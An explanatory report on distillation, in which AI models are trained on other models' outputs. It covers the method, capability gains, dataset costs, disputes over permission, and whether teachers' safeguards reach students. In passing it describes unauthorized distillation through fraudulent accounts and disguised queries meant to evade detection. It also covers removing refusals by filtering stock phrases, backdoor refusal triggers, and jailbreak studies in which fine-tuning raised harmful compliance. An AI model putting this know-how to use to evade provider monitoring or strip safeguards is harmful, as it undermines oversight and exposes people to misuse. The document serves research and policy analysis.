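# Developers' responsibility for the training of other AI models on their outputs

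## What distillation and synthetic data are, and why permission is disputed

Distillation is the training of one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers often do this with their own models, because a small student is cheaper and faster to run than a large teacher. But the companies with the strongest models also sell access to them, and buyers can train their own models on the text they receive. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each reported users doing this on a large scale. Toner (2026) says in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that all three treat it as a breach of their terms when the aim is to build a competing model. Toner leads a Georgetown University research center on security and technology and is a former member of OpenAI's board.

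A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each about the length of a short word or part of one. To write, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The scores depend on the model's parameters, billions of numbers that training adjusts. Pre-training adjusts them on an enormous body of text, much of it from the public internet. Fine-tuning is a later, much smaller round of training on chosen examples. In supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a prompt with a good answer, and training makes that answer more likely.

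Customers of a leading model usually do not have its parameters. Their software sends prompts through an API (application programming interface) and receives answers, and the provider charges by the token. Distillation through an API therefore cannot copy a model outright. Toner describes it as a way to speed up or skip certain stages of a larger training pipeline.

### The 2015 method

The name "distillation" comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015) by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, who worked on image and speech recognition at Google. Averaging the predictions of many neural networks improved accuracy, but running all of them for every user took too much computation, so the researchers wanted a single small network that behaved like the whole group.

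Ordinary training would give the small network a picture and the correct label. Hinton and colleagues added the probabilities that the large model assigns to the wrong labels. Their example is a photograph of a BMW. A good classifier gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability and "carrot" a far tinier one, and the ratio between the two holds information about what cars look like that the bare label leaves out. The difficulty is that a confident model puts these probabilities so close to zero that they hardly affect training. The remedy is a temperature, T, which divides every score (or logit, z) before the conversion into probabilities:

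probability of class i = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose the teacher's logits for BMW, garbage truck and carrot are 4, 2 and 0. At temperature 1, the exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 1, which gives probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. At temperature 2, the logits are halved to 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities become about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The ranking is the same, but the combined probability of the two wrong classes rises from 13% to about a third.

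The student's training then minimizes a weighted sum of two terms:

loss = a · H(y, s(1)) + (1 − a) · T² · KL(t(T) ‖ s(T))

Here y is the correct label, s(1) is the student's probabilities at temperature 1, and t(T) and s(T) are the teacher's and the student's probabilities at the higher temperature T. H is the ordinary cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the student gives to the correct label. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ t · log(t / s), which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and grows as they move apart. Hinton and colleagues wrote the second term as a cross-entropy too, but Song and Zheng (2026) explain in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* that the two versions differ only by a quantity that depends on the teacher alone, so the same student minimizes both. Softening the probabilities divides the second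 term's effect on the parameters by roughly T², and the factor T² compensates for this. The weight a is chosen by trial, and the 2015 experiments generally went best when the correct labels counted for much less than the teacher's probabilities.

A student with logits 4, 0 and 2 shows what the second term adds. It correctly ranks the BMW first but ranks the carrot above the truck. Its cross-entropy is 0.14, the same as for a perfect copy of the teacher, so the label alone cannot correct the mistake. The divergence at temperature 2 is 0.15, or 0.62 after multiplication by T², compared with zero for the perfect copy. The correction to the two misplaced scores is about three times as strong as it would be at temperature 1.

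Hinton and colleagues' large network made 67 errors on a standard test of handwritten digits. A smaller "student" network made 146 after ordinary training and 74 when it also learned from the large network's softened probabilities. When the researchers removed every 3 from the student's training images, it still recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test after they adjusted a single parameter controlling how readily it answered "3". They chose that adjustment using the test data, which somewhat inflates the figure. Even so, the student had learned most of what it needed to recognize a 3 from the large network's probabilities on the other digits.

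### When only text comes back

A language model is in effect a classifier whose classes are tokens, so the same loss works at every position in a text. The loss requires the teacher and student to share a vocabulary, and it requires access to the teacher's probabilities. A developer distilling its own model can arrange both, but an outside customer often can't. APIs widely returned token probabilities early on, but many providers have since restricted them because of the risk of extraction (Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026, *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*).

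The remaining option is to train on the text itself. The dominant and simplest approach, according to *SODA* (2026), is to send prompts to the teacher, save the answers and fine-tune the student on the pairs. Each token of a saved answer works like a bare label. If the teacher in the example above answered a hundred times, it would write "BMW" about 87 times, "garbage truck" 12 times and "carrot" once or twice. A student would need to be fine-tuned on many such answers to approach the probabilities that the full list supplies at once. Text has the advantage of length, since an answer can run to thousands of tokens. If the answer includes the teacher's reasoning trace (the text a model writes while working towards its answer), the student also gets examples of how to break a problem down. Partly for this reason, several developers now hide or summarize the traces.

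The teacher can also write the questions. In *Self-Instruct* (2022), a language model generated new tasks and answers, which the researchers filtered and used to train the same model to follow instructions. This is useful because good prompts are scarce. A company that wants a model to be better at repairing software, for example, needs thousands of varied repair jobs before it can collect solutions.

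A teacher model can also grade a student's work. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, points out that checking that 1 + 2 = 3 takes little ability, but judging whether an entire codebase has been converted correctly into another programming language takes a very capable model. A student trained on such scores may never train on any text the teacher wrote. CNAS also lists data cleaning, in which the teacher removes duplicates and errors from material that came from elsewhere.

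A known weakness of plain fine-tuning on a teacher model's answers is that the student model trains by continuing the teacher's text but in use must continue its own, mistakes included. A flawless solution doesn't show how to recover from a wrong second step. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) introduced a method in which the student writes its own attempts and the teacher gives feedback on them. More recent versions need only the teacher's text. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained an additional model to tell the teacher's answers from the student's and used its classifications as the student's reward. Their teacher was GPT-5-Chat, a proprietary OpenAI model.

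Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, had the teacher write a marking scheme for each problem. They gave it four of its own answers and eight of the student's attempts, and asked for four to twelve weighted criteria that captured what the attempts lacked. The teacher then marked each attempt against each criterion, without any indication of which model had written it, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. On one number theory problem, a sound but incomplete attempt earned 17 points out of 22 and a fabricated derivation earned 5. With an open-weight teacher (one whose parameters anyone can download), this method raised a small student's average on four mathematics competitions from 15.6% to 45.9%, compared with 17.3% for plain fine-tuning on the teacher's answers. It also takes many more calls to the teacher per problem.

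Synthetic data is a broader term for training data that a model wrote, graded or edited. It overlaps with distillation but is not the same thing. AWS's *Customize a model with distillation in Amazon Bedrock* uses the term for the teacher's responses in Amazon's distillation service, and Toner describes making synthetic data as one of the common uses of distillation today. However, a model that trains on its own filtered output uses synthetic data without a separate teacher.

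The student does not have to be small, either. Song and Zheng describe developers combining several specialist models into one student. They also describe self-distillation, in which one version of a model receives extra help, such as the solution to a problem, and another version learns to match its predictions without that help. A company can also use a competitor's outputs for one stage in training its own very large model, and this worries the leading developers more than the making of small, cheap models does.

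### Who trains on outputs

Distillation is least controversial when developers use it on their own models. Google distills its fast, inexpensive Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, and Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes the practice as routine among leading labs.

Some providers let customers train certain models on their outputs. In October 2024, OpenAI's *Model Distillation in the API* (2024) invited customers to store the answers of its large models and fine-tune its smaller ones on them. With Amazon's service, the customer uploads prompts and picks an approved pair of teacher and student models, and the service generates the teacher's answers and fine-tunes the student on them. In both cases, the student is a model from the provider's own list, on the provider's own platform. Access has been narrowing. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page records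 that fine-tuning closed on May 7, 2026 to organizations that had never used it, and that the remaining customers will lose the ability to start new jobs on January 6, 2027. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Model Distillation is now generally available* (2025) included Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 among the teachers, but AWS's later *Prerequisites for model distillation* lists only Amazon and Meta teachers and notes that distillation of Anthropic models is "not currently available". Neither company's notice gives a reason for the change.

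Academics and hobbyists usually have no such arrangement. Toner says distillation is common in outside research and largely accepted, as long as the researchers are not building a commercial competitor. CNAS, which takes a hard line on Chinese companies, lists the Allen Institute for AI's open-weight Olmo 3 as an example of legitimate use.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese rivals, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of conducting more than 16 million exchanges (each a prompt and its response) with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic said the companies wanted answers to train on, tasks for reinforcement learning and, in DeepSeek's case, grades.

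The boundaries between these groups are less firm than their names suggest. *Adversarial Distillation*, by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, defines authorized distillation as distillation within a company or under the permissive license of an open model. A graduate student who queries a closed model for a paper fits neither description, though few people would call that student an adversary. CNAS reserves "adversarial" for unauthorized access that serves a foreign adversary or entities under its jurisdiction, so an American start-up that broke the same terms would fall outside the definition. Words like "attack" and "theft" imply that the provider's terms are fair. "Unauthorized distillation", meaning any distillation that breaks those terms, covers both the student and the start-up without implying this.

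Permission was an issue from the start. In *Alpaca*, published in March 2023, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 to expand 175 human-written tasks into 52,000 examples, for less than $500. The Stanford team then fine-tuned Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on the examples for less than another $100. In an informal blind test by five of the researchers, Alpaca won 90 comparisons and OpenAI's model won 89, a surprising result at that price. The team barred commercial use, partly because OpenAI's terms prohibited developing competing models. Other groups soon trained open models in the same way, and by late 2024 OpenAI was selling a version of the practice under its own supervision. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that wrote out its reasoning in full, along with smaller models based on Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen and trained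 on R1's outputs. OpenAI has since alleged that DeepSeek itself trained on OpenAI's outputs without permission and disguised the origin of its queries to evade detection.

### What is in dispute

People disagree about whether a student model gains enough from its teacher to matter. Toner told the Senate that it is unclear from public information how much distillation has boosted Chinese AI, and that distillation is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese companies keep up. CNAS considers the existing evidence sufficient to treat distillation as a significant strategic threat. The disagreement is hard to settle partly because nobody outside the companies can train the same model twice, once with the disputed data and once without it.

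It is also unclear how far a provider can control what happens to text it has sold. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that every method on its list of adversarial techniques also has benign uses, and a request to grade an answer looks much the same whoever sends it. Toner warns that many measures against distillation would also flag legitimate customers.

There is also disagreement about who should decide whether others may train on a model's outputs. For now providers mostly do, by writing the terms of service and closing accounts. Anthropic argues that student models trained without permission are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop a model from, for instance, helping to develop bioweapons. That is a reason for control besides protecting the company's sales. But a provider that decides who may train on its model's outputs also decides who may compete with it, and its terms may not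 reflect the interests of researchers, customers and governments.

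## How much capability a student gains in training experiments

Alpaca's near tie with OpenAI's model in 2023 suggested that a few hundred dollars' worth of outputs could close most of the gap between an open model and a proprietary one. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* and largely rejected it. Later experiments showed they were too pessimistic about reasoning and coding, but supported their view that the student's base model matters a great deal.

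### Imitating ChatGPT

The Berkeley team fine-tuned three models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, GPT-2 and two sizes of Meta's LLaMA, on ChatGPT's answers. They used up to about 150 million tokens of these answers, most of them from conversations that users had posted online. Crowd workers compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the best student's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

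The benchmark scores were much less favorable. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 20 before this training and 15 after it, compared with 31 for ChatGPT. The student had instead learned ChatGPT's manner. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the student did so 81% of the time, up from 13% before training, and nearly all of its answers, including the wrong ones, now had an authoritative tone.

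Imitating ChatGPT on a narrow task worked better. The researchers had ChatGPT write about 6,000 questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, and the 13-billion-parameter model scored 27 after training on them. They concluded that matching ChatGPT on all tasks would take a dataset closer in size to those used for pre-training, and that developers of open models would gain more from better base models. They had tried only plain fine-tuning on simple collections of answers, and acknowledged that better-chosen data might work better.

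### Training on reasoning traces

By early 2025, open base models were much stronger and some teacher models produced long reasoning traces. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek fine-tuned six Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples made with R1. About 600,000 of these were reasoning examples, and DeepSeek sampled several solutions to each problem and kept only correct ones. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong US high-school students, the 32-billion-parameter student solved 72.6% of the problems on an average attempt, and the 1.5-billion-parameter student solved 28.9%. R1 itself scored 79.8%, and GPT-4o, which did not produce long traces, scored 9.3%. DeepSeek owned the teacher, but the students learned only from text, so an outside customer with access to R1's full traces could have done the same.

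DeepSeek also trained the same 32-billion-parameter base model by reinforcement learning, without a teacher. The model made 16 attempts at each question. After more than 10,000 steps of 512 attempts each, or over five million attempts, it scored 47.0% on AIME, 25.6 points below the distilled version. On competition programming it scored 40.2%, compared with 57.2% for the distilled version. This comparison leaves out the cost of training R1, a 671-billion-parameter model, but when a company buys outputs from a finished teacher, someone else has already paid that cost.

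Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, looked for the smallest dataset that would work. They gathered 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking produce a reasoning trace and answer for each. They then cut these to 1,000, mainly by dropping questions that either of two Qwen models could already solve, and chose from the rest to cover 50 subjects and favor long traces. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the 1,000 examples took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs and raised its AIME score from 26.7% to 50.0%. The score reached 56.7% when the researchers also kept the model from finishing early by adding the word "Wait" to its trace. Fine-tuning on 1,000 randomly chosen examples instead gave 36.7%.

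All the models below belong to the Qwen2.5-32B family. MATH-500 contains competition problems, and GPQA Diamond contains 198 doctoral-level science questions. Scores are percentages.

| Additional training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Instruct version as released) | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 | Muennighoff and colleagues |
| Reinforcement learning, no teacher | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | *DeepSeek-R1* |
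| 1,000 chosen Gemini examples | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 | Muennighoff and colleagues |
| All 59,000 Gemini examples | 53.3 | 92.8 | 58.1 | Muennighoff and colleagues |
| 800,000 R1 examples | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | *DeepSeek-R1* |

The rows are not strictly comparable because DeepSeek started from the plain base model and averaged many attempts per question, while Muennighoff and colleagues started from the Instruct version and counted one attempt. AIME has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points. The effect of using all 59,000 examples instead of 1,000 has a 95% confidence interval from 13 points worse to 20 points better. The larger DeepSeek dataset gave the best score on all three tests, but it also came from a stronger teacher.

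*The Distillation Game* (2026) repeated this kind of test with newer commercial teachers and a small student, Llama-3.2-3B. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the student's score rose from 0.76% to between 52% and 55% after training on traces from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash. Training on questions and answers without traces raised it only to 3.4%. Part of the gain from traces may be formatting, because a starting score below 1% probably means that the student rarely answered in the required form before training. On the harder MATH benchmark, the student scored between 12% and 16% after training on traces and 11% after training without them.

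### Why 1,000 examples can be enough

Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that Qwen's pre-training already included large amounts of reasoning, and that their examples merely activated an ability it had. One detail of their data supports this. Their grader judged only 53.6% of the answers in the 1,000 examples to be correct, so the student can't have gained mainly by memorizing right answers. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which presents the same experiment, states more firmly that reasoning ability is latent in the pretrained parameters.

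*Solving Without Stopping* (2026) tests this more directly by measuring both how often students succeeded on one attempt and how many problems they could solve given many attempts. The two measures differ because a model that solves a problem once in fifty tries has some ability to solve it but can't do so reliably. Distillation raised every student's success rate on a single attempt, but never to the share of problems the student could already solve in many attempts before distillation. That share changed by about a tenth or less in most of the runs, though it grew by 13 percentage points for a 4-billion-parameter student that had first been fine-tuned on the teacher's own answers. In these runs, distillation mostly made existing ability more reliable and added a little new ability.

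This also helps explain the 2023 results. LLaMA had much less existing capability to activate, and a modest set of chat answers could not teach it the facts it lacked.

### Why reinforcement learning still needs the student's attempts

Distillation doesn't replace reinforcement learning, which works on what the student itself writes. DeepSeek's method gives attempt i at a question an "advantage":

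Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and the student gets 4 of 16 attempts right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes correct attempts more likely and wrong ones less likely. If all 16 attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and the question provides no training signal, so the student needs some ability before this training can start. The student also has to generate every attempt itself, which takes computing power.

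In DeepSeek's early trials, reinforcement learning did not meaningfully improve the AIME scores of models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, and their longer answers tended to become repetitive. Small models can still improve, however. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialized in mathematics reached 22.3% after about 10,000 steps, compared with 7.9% for its ordinary instruction-tuned version.

Reinforcement learning can follow distillation, because a distilled student starts with more correct attempts. DeepSeek did not try this but expected it to improve its distilled models substantially. It also wrote that progress beyond the current limits might still require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. Nathan Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, writes that distillation is most valuable in supervised fine-tuning and in mid-training,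 a stage between pre-training and fine-tuning. He doubts that Chinese companies use the strongest closed models as teachers during reinforcement learning, because model graders are messy and the price is too high.

### When a student is too weak for its teacher

A stronger teacher does not always produce a stronger student. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) compared training on long reasoning traces with training on short ones, and training from a large teacher with training from a smaller one. Small students sometimes did worse with the long traces or the large teacher. The problem was worse for base models than for instruction-tuned ones, and usually milder for models specialized in mathematics, which suggests that a lack of background knowledge is part of the cause. In *Solving Without Stopping*, students with 1.7 and 0.6 billion parameters that learned to write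 long traces reached a tenth or less of the teacher's accuracy on the 2026 AIME. Their main weakness was producing too few answers, rather than producing bad ones.

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, found a formula for this effect. They trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and measured cross-entropy on ordinary text, where lower is better. The students learned from the teacher's full token probabilities during pre-training. The formula is:

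L_S = L_T + M · (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ

M = L_T^(−c₀) · (1 + (L_T / (d₁ · L₀))^(1/f₁))^(−c₁·f₁)

L_S and L_T are the cross-entropies of the student and the teacher, N is the number of parameters in the student, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. L₀ is the cross-entropy that the same student would reach by ordinary training on the same amount of text. The other letters are positive constants that the researchers fitted to their results.

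The part in brackets shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more text, so a student with unlimited size and data would match its teacher. M grows as the teacher improves, because a better teacher's predictions are harder for the student to reproduce. A better teacher therefore lowers the first term and raises the second. In an invented example, if L_T falls from 2.4 to 2.2 but the second term rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the student gets worse because its cross-entropy rises from 2.6 to 2.7. Busbridge and colleagues observed this "capacity gap" in their experiments, and their formula matched the measured results to within about 1%. The teacher's size affected the student only through the teacher's cross-entropy.

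They also worked out when distillation saves computing power. If a teacher already exists, distillation beats ordinary training up to an amount of data that grows with the size of the student. Beyond that amount, ordinary training does at least as well. A developer that would have to train a teacher just for one student should train the student directly. A company that buys a competitor's outputs has the advantage of a teacher that already exists. But we can't use the formula to calculate how much such a company gains, because API customers rarely receive full probabilities and the experiments measured how well students predicted English web text, not how well they reasoned.

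### Coding and agent tasks

An agent works on a task by issuing a command, reading the result and deciding what to do next, often many times. The record of one attempt is called a trajectory, and researchers now fine-tune students on trajectories just as they do on written answers. Much of this work uses Terminal-Bench, a set of practical tasks that a model carries out by typing commands into a computer.

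In *FACET* (2026), training on 1,200 successful trajectories raised Qwen3.5-4B from 17.6% to 24.7% on version 2.1 of the benchmark, Qwen3.5-9B from 27.3% to 35.6%, and Qwen3.5-27B from 40.8% to 47.6%. The last score is 1.5 points below that of a Qwen3.5 model about 15 times as large. *Toward Scalable Terminal Task Synthesis via Skill Graphs* (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter student on 10,680 trajectories from MiniMax M2.7, including failed ones, and the student outscored a 480-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on version 2.0. In *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), increasing the number of long trajectories from 1,000 to about 3,000 raised the score on version 2.1 to 60.7% with no sign of leveling off, so more data may still help.

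*What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) compared four teacher models. The researchers collected 8,100 successful trajectories from each teacher on a common set of tasks, then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on each teacher's set. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest benchmark score of the four teachers, 69.4%, but its students had the lowest scores, 5.6% for the 8B model and 15.5% for the 32B model. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored only 39.3%, but its students scored highest, at 10.5% and 20.6%.

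The researchers attribute this to how the teachers worked. Claude finished in fewer than four turns on average, while DeepSeek took more than seven and more often inspected the relevant files before changing anything. When the researchers excluded these inspection steps from the training, the larger DeepSeek student dropped from 20.6% to 13.8%. Training on 2,500 failed DeepSeek trajectories brought the 32-billion-parameter student to 16.1%, slightly above the result from 8,100 successful Claude trajectories. The smaller student reached only 3.5% when trained on failures. However, all four teachers had solved the tasks in the comparison, so Claude's ability to solve harder ones could not help its students. With 15,300 trajectories, Qwen3-32B rose to 24.3%, about seven times its starting score but still far below any of the teachers' scores.

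*SWE-OPD* (2026) trained student models on their own attempts at software tasks, with a teacher model scoring the tokens they wrote. This improved both Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-4.5-Air on three versions of SWE-bench, a test based on real software problems. It also worked when the teacher, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, divided text into tokens differently from the student. The students still improved when the teacher scored only a single batch of attempts, made before training began. The method needs token scores from the teacher, which many APIs no longer provide.

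### The price of a dataset

A dataset the size of DeepSeek's is cheap by the standards of the industry. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who follows model releases on his weblog, gives the price of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 as $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Assume that an answer with its reasoning runs to 5,000 tokens. Then:

800,000 answers × 5,000 tokens = 4 billion tokens

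4,000 million tokens × $40 per million = $160,000

That is 20 cents per answer, compared with about one cent for Alpaca's much shorter examples. The assumed length is realistic, since DeepSeek's 804,745 examples averaged 5,355 tokens, which would bring the total to about $172,000. Prompts of 200 tokens each would add only about $1,300. Discarding answers adds far more, and a buyer who keeps one in four pays $640,000 for a dataset of the same size. Buyers can also be charged for hidden reasoning. Willison paid $1.28 for a response from Claude Sonnet 5.5 that used 128,000 tokens of reasoning and never produced the picture he had asked for.

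For comparison, DeepSeek put the computing cost of making its own dataset at $10,000, and of the whole R1 project at $294,000. Both figures are based on a rental price of $2 per GPU hour and exclude the pre-training of the base model. Muennighoff and colleagues needed 394 GPU hours to fine-tune a model on 59,000 examples. At that rate, 800,000 examples would take about 5,300 hours, or $11,000 at the same rental price. The 800,000 answers would cost roughly 15 times as much as the training on them, but a set of 1,000 answers would cost $200.

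Using the same model as a grader in reinforcement learning would be more expensive. Reading five million attempts of 5,000 tokens each would cost $200,000, and writing a 500-token assessment of each would add $100,000. A large company could afford that, so Lambert's objection about price is not decisive at this scale. However, agent training involves much longer records, and the cost rises with their length.

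### Gains beyond the benchmarks, and for rivals

Most of these experiments test a student on tasks close to its training data, and results on other tasks are mixed. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) used a smaller expert model as the teacher and trained the student on mathematics alone. With the ordinary method, the student's score on the GPQA science questions rose from 38.9% to 54.4%, higher than the teacher's 51.8%, while its score for following instructions fell from 26.3% to 25.9%. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026), which promotes an alternative to distillation, found gains of 0.6 to 0.9 points on 16 benchmarks close to the training data and losses of 0.3 to 2.5 points on 15 others.

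Training on narrow data can weaken a student's other capabilities, and broader data can prevent this. In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (2026), students that trained only on school arithmetic fell below their starting level on other tests, even with a stronger teacher. Adding 10% of more varied data put an 8-billion-parameter student above its starting level on all five benchmarks. Distillation during pre-training also gives mixed results. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), distilled students often outscored their teachers on individual benchmarks. *Distilled Pretraining* found that distilled models gained more from extra computation when answering but became worse at learning from examples in a prompt.

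Nearly all of these benchmarks have answers that a program can check, so they are weak evidence of how well a student can write, exercise judgment or work for months on a real product. They also don't measure whether the student keeps the teacher's safeguards. Some scores may be inflated, because the students' training data may have included test questions. DeepSeek removed training text that shared ten-word sequences with the tests, but acknowledged that this method misses paraphrases.

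Inferring what a rival laboratory gains is even harder, because the students in these experiments are mostly small open models, while a leading Chinese company starts with a much stronger model and has its own data and reinforcement learning. The same purchased answers might add less to such a model, or they might fill a particular gap at an important stage. In *keeping up with the gpts*, Epoch AI, a group that researches AI trends, expects that training on rivals' outputs mainly helps a company catch up rather than overtake.

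Most of the experiments compare a distilled student with the same model before distillation, so they measure the value of having any teacher. The value of access to a particular closed model is how much better its students are than those of the best teacher the rival may freely use instead. That difference can be small or even negative. Yang and colleagues got better students from DeepSeek-V3.2 than from Claude, and Muennighoff and colleagues improved on their own model by replacing Gemini's traces with those of the open-weight R1.

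## Which safeguards and traits reach the student in training experiments

Anthropic's argument that students trained without permission are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards depends partly on where those safeguards are. Some are in the model's parameters, because the developer has trained it to refuse certain requests. Others are outside the model, where programs screen prompts and answers and the developer monitors individual accounts for misuse. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured the capabilities of Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 with these outside filters turned off, according to its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). A company that trains on a model's answers doesn't get the filters or the monitoring, and has to build its own if it wants any.

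Refusals do reach customers as text, but a student may see very few of them. A company that buys solutions to mathematics and coding problems seldom sends a prompt that the teacher would refuse. If it then keeps only correct solutions, as DeepSeek did with R1's reasoning examples, it also discards any refusals, intentionally or not. A company that wanted to remove refusals could search for stock phrases and delete the answers that contain them.

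*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* suggests that training on a teacher's text transfers refusals poorly, even when the teacher refuses reliably. In this 2026 study, the teachers had a "backdoor" that made them refuse almost every prompt containing a certain trigger. Students trained on the teachers' text inherited little of this behavior, while students trained on the teachers' token probabilities could inherit substantially more. Ordinary safeguards also appear only on certain prompts, so a student that rarely trains on such prompts may fail to learn them.

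Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* that fine-tuning an open-weight model on outputs from a well-safeguarded model can still increase the open-weight model's harmful capabilities.

### Refusals before and after distillation

A student that starts as a finished chat model already refuses some requests, and further training can weaken those refusals. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled three small chat models from larger models in the same families, using a standard dataset of about 15,000 harmless instructions. The students learned from both the dataset's answers and the teacher's token probabilities. For comparison, the researchers trained the same models on the answers alone. The table gives the percentage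 of harmful requests that each model complied with on two safety tests.

| Student | Test | Before training | After training without a teacher | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | HarmBench | 12.2 | 22.5 | 39.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 28.7 | 30.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | HarmBench | 11.6 | 13.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 53.2 | 51.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | HarmBench | 17.7 | 31.9 | 30.8 |
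| Qwen2.5-3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 41.7 | 41.0 |

Distillation made every student more compliant with harmful requests on both tests. But in half of the comparisons, training without a teacher increased compliance slightly more, so fine-tuning in general seems to cause much of the increase. The format of the examples also mattered. Without the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's, distillation raised Gemma's SORRY-Bench figure only to 19.2%, although Llama's HarmBench figure still reached 29.8%.

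In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to make students safer using only a teacher's text, as an outside customer would have to. They sent OpenAI's o1-mini about 28,000 jailbreak prompts (prompts worded to get around a model's refusals) in ten languages, and fine-tuned three open models on its responses. On a separate test, o1-mini gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of prompts. After training, Gemma-2-2B's unsafe rate rose from 5.0% to 21.6%, Qwen3-8B's from 5.7% to 8.3%, and Llama-3-8B's from 12.5% to 13.9%, though Llama's difference could be due to chance.

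This result is surprising because the dataset was mostly refusals. The researchers suspect the cause was o1-mini's more nuanced replies, such as careful discussions of sensitive history, which made up a third of the data according to a grading model. Removing these replies reduced the damage and in some cases reversed it. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) points to a similar problem in reasoning traces. A 7-billion-parameter student fine-tuned on safe responses from DeepSeek-R1 still produced harmful ones, and jailbreaks succeeded 45.0% of the time. That rate fell to 21.0% when the researchers removed five risky reasoning patterns from the training examples, but it did not improve when they removed only four and left in the one they call "weak vacillation".

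The six students that DeepSeek released with R1 are a more realistic case, because DeepSeek made them for general use. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, compared them with the instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models of the same sizes. On risky questions in Chinese, four of the six students refused less often than their counterparts, by 0.9 to 4.5 percentage points. Yet four of the six gave fewer harmful answers. The smallest student's harmful answers fell from 15.8% to 7.1%, while those of the 14- and 32-billion-parameter students rose from zero to 1.3% and 0.9%. All six did worse at recognizing discriminatory content, which was the most consistent loss.

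These pairs don't strictly compare the same model before and after distillation. DeepSeek built the 32-billion-parameter student on Qwen's plain base model, while the model it was compared with had already received instruction and safety training. The student's harm rate of 0.9% is therefore better evidence that R1's examples taught it some restraint than that distillation removed any.

### Government tests of released models

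Tests of leading Chinese models show a larger gap. In September 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for US reference models. OpenAI alleges that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, but CAISI did not attribute the gap to distillation, and DeepSeek may have done less safety training.

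Moonshot, one of the companies that Anthropic accused in February 2026, released Kimi K3 that July. The UK's AI Security Institute and the American center CAISI found in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) that the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop software exploits or attack a simulated corporate network.

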